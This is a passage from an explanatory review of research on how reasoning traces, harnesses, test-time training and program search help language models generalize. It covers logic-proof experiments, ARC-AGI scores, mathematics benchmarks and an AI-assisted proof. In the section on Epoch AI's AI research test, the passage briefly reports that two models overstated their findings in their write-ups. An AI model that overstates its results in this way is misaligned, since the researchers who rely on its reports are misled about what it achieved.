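| Steps | No checking | Half of errors caught | 90 percent of errors caught |
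|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 60% | 90% |
| 500 | 1% | 8% | 60% |

If checks catch 90 percent of errors, written reasoning stays more accurate than guessing for up to about 500 steps instead of about 50. False alarms have little effect on accuracy in this calculation, since the model only repeats a correct step. But the calculation assumes that checks are equally likely to catch any error. A model that has misunderstood a rule may make the same mistake when it checks its work, whereas an external proof checker would not.

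The assumption of a constant error rate can also be too favorable to written reasoning. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* (Galanti, 2026) reports that when models must work through many unfamiliar steps without shortcuts, their accuracy on the next step falls as the chain grows. But direct guesses also rarely stay 60 percent accurate as problems get longer, because that requires some feature of the question that indicates the answer without the intermediate steps.

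### Varied problems and deep problems

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) compared written reasoning with direct answers on more than 23 million statements of propositional logic, which are built from simpler statements using "and", "or" and "if … then". The model has to decide whether a statement is true regardless of whether its parts are true. For example, "if p, then p or q" is always true, but "if p, then q" is not.

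A search program wrote a proof or a failed search for each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The program tries the possible steps in a fixed order and backtracks at dead ends. The researchers fine-tuned existing language models either to write the whole search, including the dead ends, and then the answer (reasoning models), or to write only the answer (direct models). Both kinds trained on the same statements, whose proofs were no longer than the median for their problem set, and were then tested on statements with longer proofs. Each model had high accuracy on new statements with proofs of lengths seen in training.

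There were four problem sets. One included all statements of up to five parts, and another all statements of up to seven parts that use only "if … then". These two sets are broad, meaning they contain many different statements of a given size, and their proofs usually take few steps. The other two are narrower, and their proofs take more steps. In one of these, the membership set, the model has to determine whether a given name occurs in a long list joined by "or".

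The pigeonhole set has the deepest problems. The model is given the holes each pigeon may occupy and has to decide whether certain pairs of pigeons must share one. For example, if pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or 3 and pigeon 2 is in hole 3, the statement that they must share hole 3 is false, because pigeon 1 may be in hole 1. Proofs of this type can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes.

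The table shows average accuracy on the longer problems, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Coder models. The pigeonhole models had 7 billion weights and the others 32 billion.

| Problem set | Direct answers | Written reasoning | Traces that never reached an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 |
| Only "if … then" | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 |
| Membership | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 |

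Models did better with written reasoning on both broad sets and with direct answers on both narrow ones, where the gap reached 50 percentage points on the pigeonhole problems. Tong and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models.

The mix of true and false statements also changed between training and testing. In the "if … then" set, 99 percent of the training statements were true but only 14 percent of the test statements were. The direct model still answered "true" most of the time, which accounts for its very low score. If true and false statements count equally, it scores 59 percent and the reasoning model 67 to 70, so the gap is about 10 points instead of 42. In the pigeonhole test, the direct model got every true statement and 81 percent of the false ones right, for an overall score of 83 percent. Always answering "false" would have scored 87 percent, because that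 share of the statements was false.

### Traces that never end

Nearly half of the pigeonhole traces reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without an answer, and Tong and colleagues counted these as wrong. About 72 percent of the finished traces had the right answer. If the unfinished traces had been right as often, reasoning would have trailed direct answers by about 11 points instead of 47. On the membership problems, nearly all of the reasoning model's errors were unfinished traces.

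The limit may have caused some of these failures. The pigeonhole set contains about 51,000 statements and a billion tokens, so each statement and its proof average nearly 20,000 tokens, compared with about 400 in the set of all statements. The test used the longer proofs, so some correct traces may have barely fit within the limit or exceeded it. The test therefore doesn't separate the difficulty of long reasoning from the difficulty of producing a long text, and the model might have done better with a more compact way to write the same proofs.

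The direct model may also have benefited from how narrow the set is. Tong and colleagues built the 51,000 pigeonhole statements from only 36 underlying conditions, by grouping their parts with brackets in every possible way. Moving the brackets can change the length of the proof but not the answer. A direct model could therefore answer some test questions by recognizing a condition from training, while the reasoning model had to write out a new and longer search. Reusing computation from training in this way works well as long as the new problems are old ones in another form.

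Tong and colleagues tested whether the reasoning model's advantage on broad problems came from training on proofs or from writing them. They took models already trained to write proofs, then trained one copy to answer directly and another to keep writing proofs. On the set of all statements, median accuracy was 69 percent for the copy that answered directly and 82 percent for the one that wrote proofs. On the "if … then" set, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. Training on proofs was therefore not enough, and the models also needed to write the steps at inference. On the pigeonhole set, however, a much smaller model did better when it answered directly, with 48 percent against 2 percent, although the results varied widely between runs.

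A model can reach a correct answer through a flawed trace. The researchers used Lean to replay 100 traces from each problem set, all produced by models with 7 billion weights. On the "if … then" problems, 59 answers were correct, but only 23 of them also had a trace with no invalid steps. On the pigeonhole problems, 48 answers were correct, and 30 of them had a fully valid trace. On average, 82 percent of the steps in a pigeonhole trace came before the first error, so the model had learned the individual steps fairly well but could not reliably complete a whole trace without a mistake.

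### A small model of the tradeoff

Tong and colleagues also studied a much simpler task, called transitive inference, in which a network has to tell whether two symbols are on the same chain. There are $B$ separate chains of $D$ symbols each. The networks train only on pairs up to a certain distance apart on their chains and are tested on pairs that are farther apart. A direct network answers from the two symbols alone, while a reasoning network first lists every symbol on the chain containing one of them.

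The list has the same length and contents whether the two symbols are near or far apart, and this network ignores the order of its input. Every test input is therefore a reordering of some training input, so a reasoning network that is perfect in training is also perfect on the test. The direct network's accuracy falls roughly as $B^{-2}$, so doubling the number of chains cuts it to about a quarter. Almost all its errors are missed connections between distant symbols. With more chains, training includes more kinds of unrelated pairs, and these lower the network's scores for distant pairs in general.

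The reasoning network averages the symbols in its input and has to detect whether one of them occurs twice. With $L$ symbols, each represented by $H$ numbers, the difference it has to detect is proportional to $\sqrt{H}/L$. The reasoning network therefore needs $H$ to be about four times as large to learn chains twice as long, while the direct network needs $H$ to be only twice as large.

This explains how reasoning can help with variety and have trouble with depth, but it doesn't explain the pigeonhole result. In the small task, test traces are no longer than training traces, and deep chains are already hard to learn in training. The logic models had learned problems of familiar length well, but their traces failed when they had to be longer. Tong and colleagues also present the small task as a companion to the logic experiment, not as an account of the same mechanism.

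They also point out that their models imitated fixed, formal proofs, whereas many current reasoning models develop their own traces through reinforcement learning. Such training can reward a model for finishing, and developers can train models to use many more tokens at inference than in training. The answers were also only "true" or "false", which are easier to guess directly than a number or a program.

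### Steps learned only in certain combinations

A model can learn a step very narrowly, as the letter puzzles in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* show. The paper trained small models from scratch to move the first letter of a string to the end and to replace each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The models wrote the intermediate string before the answer and got every puzzle right when it was of a kind they had seen in training.

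Models trained on every pair of operations except two moves in a row solved 0.01 percent of the puzzles that required two moves, although they had practiced the move as both the first and the second operation. They wrote the correct intermediate string every time, so the error came in the last step. The researchers attribute the error to the model falling back on the most similar combination from training. For example, after correctly turning APPL into PPLA, it might replace the letters and answer CCYN instead of moving again to get PLAP.

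In another test, a model trained only to replace the letters and then move one was told to do these operations in the opposite order. It always wrote the wrong intermediate string but the right final answer. The order doesn't affect the final result, so the model could get the answer right by using the order it was trained on.

Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often because they added or dropped letters to reach the usual four. Models trained on one number of operations did not generalize to other numbers. Changes in format also hurt. Inserting one meaningless token did more damage than deleting or replacing one, particularly among the letters or the operation names.

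Both these failures and the success that Liang and colleagues had with short and long chains fit the bound, though they seem to contradict each other. What counts as a step depends on everything the model uses to choose it. If a model has learned "after a move, replace the letters" instead of "do whatever the next instruction requires", then a second move is an unfamiliar step, and the extra term in the bound is large. Training on a wider range of combinations would make the first rule less useful and the second more useful.

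The weakness was also easy to repair, since a model quickly generalized to unseen combinations when they made up about 0.015 percent of its fine-tuning data. Similar patterns appeared in models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights after fine-tuning on the puzzles. But the puzzles used only two operations on short strings, which is far less variety than large models normally train on, so the near-zero scores don't show how such models would do on ordinary reasoning.

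### Easy examples in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for only the final answer, without prescribing the steps, so the model might learn a procedure that works at any length or might never discover one. For one simple task and network, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that which of these happens depends on whether training includes enough easy examples.

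In this task, the input lists, in any order, the links of two chains of $n$ points each, and names a starting point. The model has to find the last point on the chain that contains the starting point. It can name other points along the way, and gets a reward only if it reaches the right end before the wrong one. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every such problem in one step. A transformer with a single layer can solve them by following the links one at a time. It can also earn a high reward by wandering back and forth on the right chain until it happens to reach the end.

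Ran-Milo and colleagues considered a network that begins with a slight preference for moving forward but also jumps between chains. They proved that if a share $c$ of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end, the probability of a forward step reaches at least $1-\varepsilon$ after a training time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This holds from any starting point, including points farther from the end than any in training. If every training problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the network's behavior barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

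The difference comes from how informative the reward is. An untrained network that starts next to the end often gets there by a forward step, and the reward makes forward steps more likely. If it starts far away, it almost always makes a long jump before it arrives. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward hardly depends on whether the network prefers to move forward. Training on easy problems makes forward steps reliable enough for the reward on hard problems to become informative.

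The error per step has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$ to keep the chance of completing a chain of $n$ steps fixed. Putting this into the formula gives a training time of order $n^4$ at most, which is much longer than $n^2$ but far shorter than exponential.

The proof assumes a very simple network, in which training changes only the weights that control attention, and it excludes training problems of intermediate difficulty. Experiments that relaxed most of these assumptions had similar results. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which each variable may depend on several others, and tested it on problems at difficulty level 15. The model did better after training only on shorter problems, from levels 1 to 10, than after training only on level 15, solving 91.6 percent rather than 52.9 percent. After training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15, it solved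 96.2 percent.

A model trained only on very easy problems also failed at the hardest level, so more easy problems are not always better. With the mixtures that worked, the model learned a method. In 98 of 100 correct solutions to problems with a single chain of variables, it first traced the chain back from the question and then calculated forward. Training stored this procedure in the weights, but the model still had to carry it out at inference for each new problem, with more steps for longer problems.

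### Puzzles that grow quickly

The best-known argument that reasoning models fail on longer problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and coauthors at Apple. They gave models puzzles whose size they could increase, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks one at a time without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* summarizes the result as a collapse in accuracy once the puzzles passed a certain complexity. Past that point, the models tended to write shorter reasoning traces.

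Accuracy can collapse on longer problems even if a model's reliability at each step stays constant. A Tower of Hanoi with $d$ disks needs at least $2^d-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. If a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, it solves 88 percent of puzzles with 7 disks, 36 percent with 10 and 2 percent with 12. On a graph, this looks like a sudden failure. Constant reliability doesn't explain the shorter traces, however.

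Alex Lawsen replied that the longest answers came close to the models' output limits or exceeded them, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. Lawsen also reported that models could write a program to print the moves of a large Tower of Hanoi. The program is short because it describes the repeated step only once. Scoring the program tests whether the model has the right method, while scoring the full list of moves also tests whether it can apply that method thousands of times without error.

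Later work supports this distinction. Galanti reports that the loss of accuracy on long chains largely disappears when models can write, run and revise code, and that even small models begin to rival much larger ones. Here the model's weights supply the method, and ordinary software does most of the computation at inference. It makes no more errors on the thousandth repetition than on the first, although a mistake in the program would make every answer wrong.

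### Keeping each call familiar

Code can repeat calls to a language model as well as simple operations. *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* (Zhang and Khattab, 2026) describes how a harness, the software around a model, can split a long task so that every call resembles the model's training. The paper uses recursive language models, described in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), in which a main model writes code that divides the input, sends the pieces to further calls and combines the results.

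Suppose a company wants to know how many of 1,000 customer messages complain about prices. The main model can write a loop that sends the messages to 20 separate model calls, 50 per call, and adds up the counts. With 32,000 messages, the task is 32 times as long and the same loop makes 640 calls, but each call still handles 50 messages. The main model's input also stays nearly the same length because the messages are kept outside it.

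Zhang and Khattab argue that language models are still poor at combining familiar skills in new ways, and that developers compensate by training them on more kinds of tasks and longer ones. They propose leaving part of this work to the harness. Models they trained on short inputs still worked on inputs 8 to 32 times longer, according to a summary by Braintrust, which makes tools for evaluating AI systems. A strategy learned in one domain also carried over to other domains where tasks split up the same way. Two tasks can look almost identical to the main model when the details that distinguish them appear only in the smaller calls.

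*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares this approach with ordinary written reasoning in a more controlled setting. One kind of model learned to work through expressions in a single long trace, and the other learned to call itself on parts of the problem, with a short context for each call. In one experiment, the training traces had fewer than 595 tokens, and in another, calls were nested at most about ten deep.

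Within these limits, both models were almost perfect. Beyond them, the accuracy of ordinary reasoning fell sharply as traces got longer and steadily as nesting got deeper. The recursive model stayed accurate at every depth and on all but the longest problems, where some individual calls were longer than any in training. The bound of Liang and colleagues would lead us to expect this, because the recursive model's steps stayed similar to those in training except on the longest problems.

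Splitting a task can change how much each error matters, although errors can still accumulate. If one of the 640 calls miscounts by one complaint, the total is off by one. But when each call depends on the previous call's result, a single error can make all the later results wrong.

A test with images suggests that models also need enough computation to use such tools consistently. *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架* (杨, 2026) describes a study in which models could crop, enlarge and measure parts of a picture while answering 2,000 visual questions. With these tools, Qwen models solved more questions at least once in eight attempts, but their accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or fell slightly. GPT-6 Luna improved on both measures when it reasoned for longer. At its highest reasoning setting, the tools raised its accuracy on a single attempt from 57.1 to 63.5 percent, and the share of questions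 it solved at least once in eight attempts from 75.4 to 82.4 percent.

A learned way of splitting tasks might also carry over to a task it doesn't suit. Suppose the company now wants to find pairs of messages that contradict each other. If the model again divides 10,000 messages into batches of 50, only about one pair in 200 will be in the same batch, and it will miss nearly every contradiction even if each call works perfectly. Braintrust looked for cases in which training with a harness made a model use the wrong strategy on a new task. It found none, but it warns that the effect is hard to measure and may still exist.

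## Tasks chosen to be new: ARC puzzles, open mathematics and research

The models in the last section mostly trained on one family of problems and then worked on longer or rearranged versions of them. Other tests use tasks whose answers can't be in the training data, such as puzzles that each have their own rule, open problems in mathematics, and research tasks in which a model must match an invention it has never seen. Memorized methods may still help with these tasks.

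### A new rule in every puzzle

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, each grid might contain two shapes, and the rule might be to color the larger one blue.

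Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Developers can raise a system's skill at almost any fixed task by training it on more examples, so a high score may only mean that they had plenty of data. ARC-AGI makes it harder to raise scores this way because every puzzle has a different rule and the official test puzzles are secret. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, without language or specialist facts, and people find most of them easy.

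According to Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, every concept needed for the public test puzzles also occurs in the public training puzzles. ARC-AGI therefore mostly tests new rules that combine familiar operations.

The ARC Prize foundation runs competitions on these puzzles and tests commercial models on secret ones. The table gives some of its mid-2025 results, in percent, from *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set that the foundation released in March 2025 to challenge reasoning models.

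| Model | How it answers | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Directly | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 3 | Directly | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | With reasoning | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | With reasoning | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | With reasoning | 35.7 | 8.6 |
| o3, high effort | With reasoning | 60.8 | 6.5 |
| o3-preview, low effort | With reasoning | 75.7 | Not listed |

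Grok 3 Mini scored three times as high as the larger Grok 3 at almost the same cost, about one cent per puzzle. They are different networks, so the gap also reflects differences in their training. On the harder puzzles, o3's score fell by 54 points, while the models that answered directly had already scored too low to fall much. The reasoning models dropped more but still scored higher on the harder puzzles.

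In December 2024, OpenAI presented o3-preview, an early version of o3. It scored 75.7 percent on ARC's secret puzzles, at a cost of about $200 per puzzle. ARC Prize later wrote that the result ended the period in which AI advanced only through larger training runs. But OpenAI had trained this version on 75 percent of the public training puzzles. The model can't have memorized answers to the secret puzzles this way, but it may have learned the format, the common concepts, and which kinds of rule to try first. Without a score for an otherwise identical model that was never trained on ARC puzzles, we can't tell how much of the result came from reasoning about something new.

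### Retraining on a puzzle's own examples

Test-time training changes the weights after a new puzzle arrives. Suppose the puzzle has example pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_k,y_k)$ and a new grid $x^{*}$. Starting from its usual weights $\theta$, the system takes a few training steps that reduce

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} L\big(f_\theta(x_j),\,y_j\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network and $L$ is the penalty for a wrong grid. This produces new weights $\theta'$. The system answers with $f_{\theta'}(x^{*})$ and then returns to $\theta$ for the next puzzle. A network could simply memorize three or four examples, so developers usually add rotated, mirrored and recolored copies.

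This method is hard to classify as either training-time or inference-time computation. The system does the work at inference, but that work produces new weights that map a grid directly to an answer, which makes it amortized optimization for a single puzzle. The puzzle also becomes less new to the network, which practices on it before answering.

In Vakde's version, a small transformer trains from scratch for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It trains on the public training puzzles and the example pairs from the public test puzzles, but not the test answers. Each puzzle also has its own set of learned numbers, which the network adds to its input. These numbers can store what is specific to that puzzle's rule, while the shared weights store what the puzzles have in common.

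Vakde's network solved 44 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 7 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. It writes no reasoning and was trained on only roughly a thousand puzzles, yet it scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 than most reasoning models in the table. The comparison is loose because those models were tested on the secret puzzles. Still, it suggests that training on ARC puzzles can raise scores considerably, so o3-preview's training on them is hard to dismiss as a factor in its score. However, Vakde's network was trained on the test puzzles' own examples, while o3-preview only received them as input.

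### Searching for a program

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program that contains no neural network. They wrote its basic visual concepts by hand. For each puzzle, AlexNot repeatedly varies and selects candidate programs, looking for a short one that turns every example input into its output.

AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Case and Danger then combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's competition, and the combined system scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the neural system's winning score as 24.03 percent, though perhaps on a different set of secret puzzles.

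ARC Prize had argued for such combinations in 2025. In its view, deep learning works only in distribution, while program search generalizes well from a few examples, but long programs are very hard to find this way. A learned network could suggest where to search, and running the programs found there would show whether they fit the examples.

Several of the strongest systems of 2026 use neural networks that write programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 percent on the competition's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. In this system, several copies of an open language model independently write and test programs, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. It runs offline on four modest graphics processors. Yi-Chia Chen won the competition with 91.25 percent on the final secret puzzles, and three other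 teams passed 85 percent.

The best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from under 10 percent to over 90 in about a year and a half, but the scores don't isolate what search or reasoning added. Inference-time search contributed, but the language models also became much better, and developers had more time to prepare for this kind of puzzle. Frieder attributes the result to many choices in design, training and inference, and one of the selected ARC-AGI-2 entries used weights trained by reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent.

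### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying actions. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports scores under two kinds of harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from move to move and compresses it when it gets long. The table shows these scores, in percent, with later ones from Faisal.

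| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | Not reported |

Each row uses the same model in both columns, so the weights can't explain the gap. The columns differ in how much of its earlier work the model still has when it chooses a move. If a model takes 30 moves to work out that touching a yellow square opens a door but keeps no note of this, it may have to work it out again.

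OpenAI had already found the same effect with an older model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but did badly on these games. Retaining its reasoning and compressing long histories tripled its scores. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings. A model that is able to learn an unfamiliar task can therefore still score low because it loses what it has learned during the task.

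In the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra had only its notes, more reasoning raised its score from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum. The total cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model needed fewer moves. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent at every setting from medium to maximum. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The model learned how to explore a game and describe its rules in training, but it had to work out each game's rules at inference.

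Frieder's system for these games works similarly and scored 75.56 percent on the public competition leaderboard. It tests guesses about the rules with short batches of actions, then saves confirmed rules, failed guesses and useful scripts in files. It does not train any weights on the test games.

### Practicing one kind of mathematics

We can't tell from ARC scores how far trained reasoning generalizes, because companies don't publish everything their models trained on. Researchers have more control over the training data when they take an open model and train it further on known problems. Sun, Hu and colleagues did this in *OMEGA* (2025), using problems from 40 templates in six areas of mathematics. They trained two 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning, with 1,000 problems for each experiment, and tested three kinds of distribution shift.

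An exploratory shift makes the same kind of problem more complex. For example, a model might train on counting the rectangles inside an octagon and be tested on counting them inside a twelve-sided polygon. Models trained on complexity levels 1 and 2 and were tested on higher levels. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose from 30 to 91 percent at the training levels and reached 83 percent at higher levels. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 percentage points at the training levels but only 8 at higher levels. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3 percent, even when training covered levels 1 to 4.

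Problems that test a compositional shift require two skills that the model has practiced only separately. Training usually improved each skill; accuracy on problems about rotated polygons, for instance, rose from 13 to 69 percent. But accuracy on the combined problems typically rose by less than 6 points. In another experiment, the original pairs of skills produced gains of 7.5 to 15 points, and replacing one or both skills with less closely related ones removed most or all of that gain.

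In a transformative shift, the problem looks familiar but the practiced method no longer works. One set of training problems asked for the roots of polynomials such as $-36x^3+272x^2-412x-240$. A solver can list the possible fractions and test each one. The test included

$$x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0$$

which has no fraction as a root. The trick is to substitute $x=t-2/t$. Most terms then cancel, which leaves

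$$t^5-\frac{32}{t^5}=4$$

This is a quadratic equation in $t^5$ (the paper has $t^2$), with solutions 8 and −4. Both give $x=\sqrt[5]{8}-\sqrt[5]{4}\approx 0.196$. The practiced method does not lead to this substitution, and listing more fractions would never find the root.

After training, accuracy was often still 0 percent on transformative problems, which need a new approach. Accuracy on one set improved by 10 points, but the model's traces showed that it was solving easy cases with the old method. On matrix problems, accuracy rose by 56 points on the practiced kind but fell from 70 to 40 percent on the kind that needed a new approach. Training had made the model more likely to use a method on problems it didn't suit.

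The experiment tests whether reasoning habits stored in the weights work on new problems, and the results depended heavily on the kind of shift. It doesn't compare reasoning with direct answers, because all these models wrote out their reasoning both before and after training. The models were small and trained on very little data. A larger model with much broader training may already know the substitution above, and then the problem would no longer be transformative for it.

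Sun and colleagues also tested four leading reasoning models of early 2025. Accuracy was near perfect on simple problems and fell toward zero on complex ones, although the answers fit within the models' length limits. The models often found the right answer early and then used many more tokens checking it, which in some traces led them to abandon correct work.

### From mathematics to law and medicine

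In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied larger changes of subject by comparing 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning on 16 tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge-based subjects such as law and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

Results varied widely between models. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they were trained on, and 12 got worse outside them. One model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while a version of it with 14 billion weights gained about 25 points in programming and 24 elsewhere. The average outside the trained subjects is negative because three models lost 23 to 28 points there. The other 15 gained 1.3 points on average.

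Models trained on mathematics or programming improved by 11.1 points on mathematics tests and 5.8 on programming tests, but lost 0.3 on the knowledge-based tests. Hu and colleagues explain that mathematics and programming both proceed by precise steps, while a legal question may require judgment about loosely connected evidence.

Some of the scores are so low that they may reflect answer formatting. One finance model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 3.26 to 1.28 percent. The questions call for "yes", "no" or "maybe", so random guessing would score about 33 percent, and the grader probably couldn't extract an answer from most of the model's responses. Training can change how a model presents its answers as well as how it reasons.

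The researchers also trained their own models, which avoids some of the differences between published models. They took a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights and trained separate copies on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or knowledge-based subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. The copy trained on knowledge-based questions improved on mathematics but got worse on knowledge-based tests. When they started from a Llama model, mathematics training added 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so training on mathematics doesn't always lower scores elsewhere. In a longer run on mathematics, the gap between trained and untrained subjects widened at first and then leveled off.

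### A conjecture proved on the third day

Nobody can have trained a model on the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed such a problem in the late 2000s. Let $p$ be a polynomial of degree $d$ that takes $n$ bits and gives a number between 0 and 1. The influence of bit $i$ is the average squared change in $p$ when that bit flips:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(p)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[(p(x)-p(x^{(i)}))^2\big]$$

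Here $x$ is a random input and $x^{(i)}$ is the same input with bit $i$ flipped. According to the conjecture, if the variance of $p$ over random inputs is at least a fixed amount, some bit has influence of at least $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$, however many bits there are. The average of $n$ bits doesn't meet this condition, because its variance is $1/(4n)$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. It is therefore not a counterexample, even though each bit has an influence of only $1/n^2$.

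The conjecture matters for quantum computing because the chance that a quantum program answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree at most twice the number of times the program reads its input. If some bit always has substantial influence, an ordinary program can read influential bits one at a time until it can estimate the answer. On most random inputs, it would need at most polynomially more reads than the quantum program.

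In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using copies of a non-public Anthropic model (PSI, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), the system analyzed earlier results, proposed approaches and checked intermediate arguments, and had a complete proof on the third day. It then improved the proof twice, and all the versions passed the proof checker Lean.

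Lean provided a way to tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one, though it didn't supply the idea for the proof. Telling them apart is difficult for a problem like this. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls a 2019 attempt that turned out to be fallacious. A reliable check also makes many unreliable attempts useful. Suppose a system writes 1,000 independent proofs, each with a 0.5 percent chance of being right. There is a 99 percent chance that at least one is right and that Lean would find it, while a person who picks one at random has only a 0.5 percent chance of getting a correct proof.

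People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, because Lean accepts a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Lean also doesn't help much if they want to understand the argument. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, some with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs.

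The solution to the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was new, but much of the relevant mathematics already existed. Other researchers had proved special cases, and a model trained on mathematical papers could draw on their methods. The model's weights supplied this background and the skill to use it, and the three-day run produced the proof. The Lean certificate can't show how far the proof departs from known methods.

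### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery in AI research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The experiment was based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method human researchers had recently published in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test had never seen the paper on it. They had to invent a training technique that produced as large an improvement as that method, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

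GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. For example, if ordinary training gave a score of 50 and the human method raised it to 60, the two models would have scored 51.5 and 50.2. Both models also overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully match the human method. They already knew of that method from training, so their results don't measure invention in the same way.

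GPT-5.6 Sol also solved long-standing mathematical problems, so a general inability to do anything new can't explain its 15 percent. One likely reason is the kind of feedback available. The table compares what a system can check for itself during each task.

| Task | What the system can check | What remains uncertain after the check |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Whether a rule reproduces the examples | Whether it is the right rule for the new grid |
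| ARC-AGI-3 | Whether an action has the predicted effect | What the goal is, at least early in the game |
| Formal proof | Whether every step is valid | How close an unfinished proof is to completion |
| New training method | Whether a training run scores higher | Whether the gain will recur, and how much more is possible |

The examples in an ARC puzzle are only a partial check on a proposed rule. If the larger shape turns blue in all three examples but is also always on the left, a program that colors the left shape blue will pass even if the intended rule depends on size. In ARC-AGI-3, the player can take an action that distinguishes the two rules, though doing so uses a move.

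A training experiment also gives a number, so progress in the Epoch test was measurable. But each measurement takes a training run, and random variation can make a useless change look good, whereas Lean rejects a false proof however many are tried. If a system tries 20 useless changes, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to help, the probability that at least one will appear to help is $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64$ percent. A system that reports its best run without repeating it will often report an improvement that isn't there, even if it records every number correctly.

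Besides checking, the way results were selected may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI chose one human invention in advance and reported how far the models fell short of it. The list of 372 successes includes proofs that were published because they succeeded, and leaves out the problems on which the same models failed. A fairer comparison would choose a set of open problems in advance, give the models a fixed budget for each, and count failures as well as successes.

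## How predictable the gains from extra inference computation are

Epoch AI gave each model in its experiment a budget of thousands of dollars, and the results of 15 and 2 percent hold only for that budget. Forecasting the results at ten times that budget would require knowing how performance changes with computation. This relationship is very regular in some board games.

### Exchanging training for search in Hex

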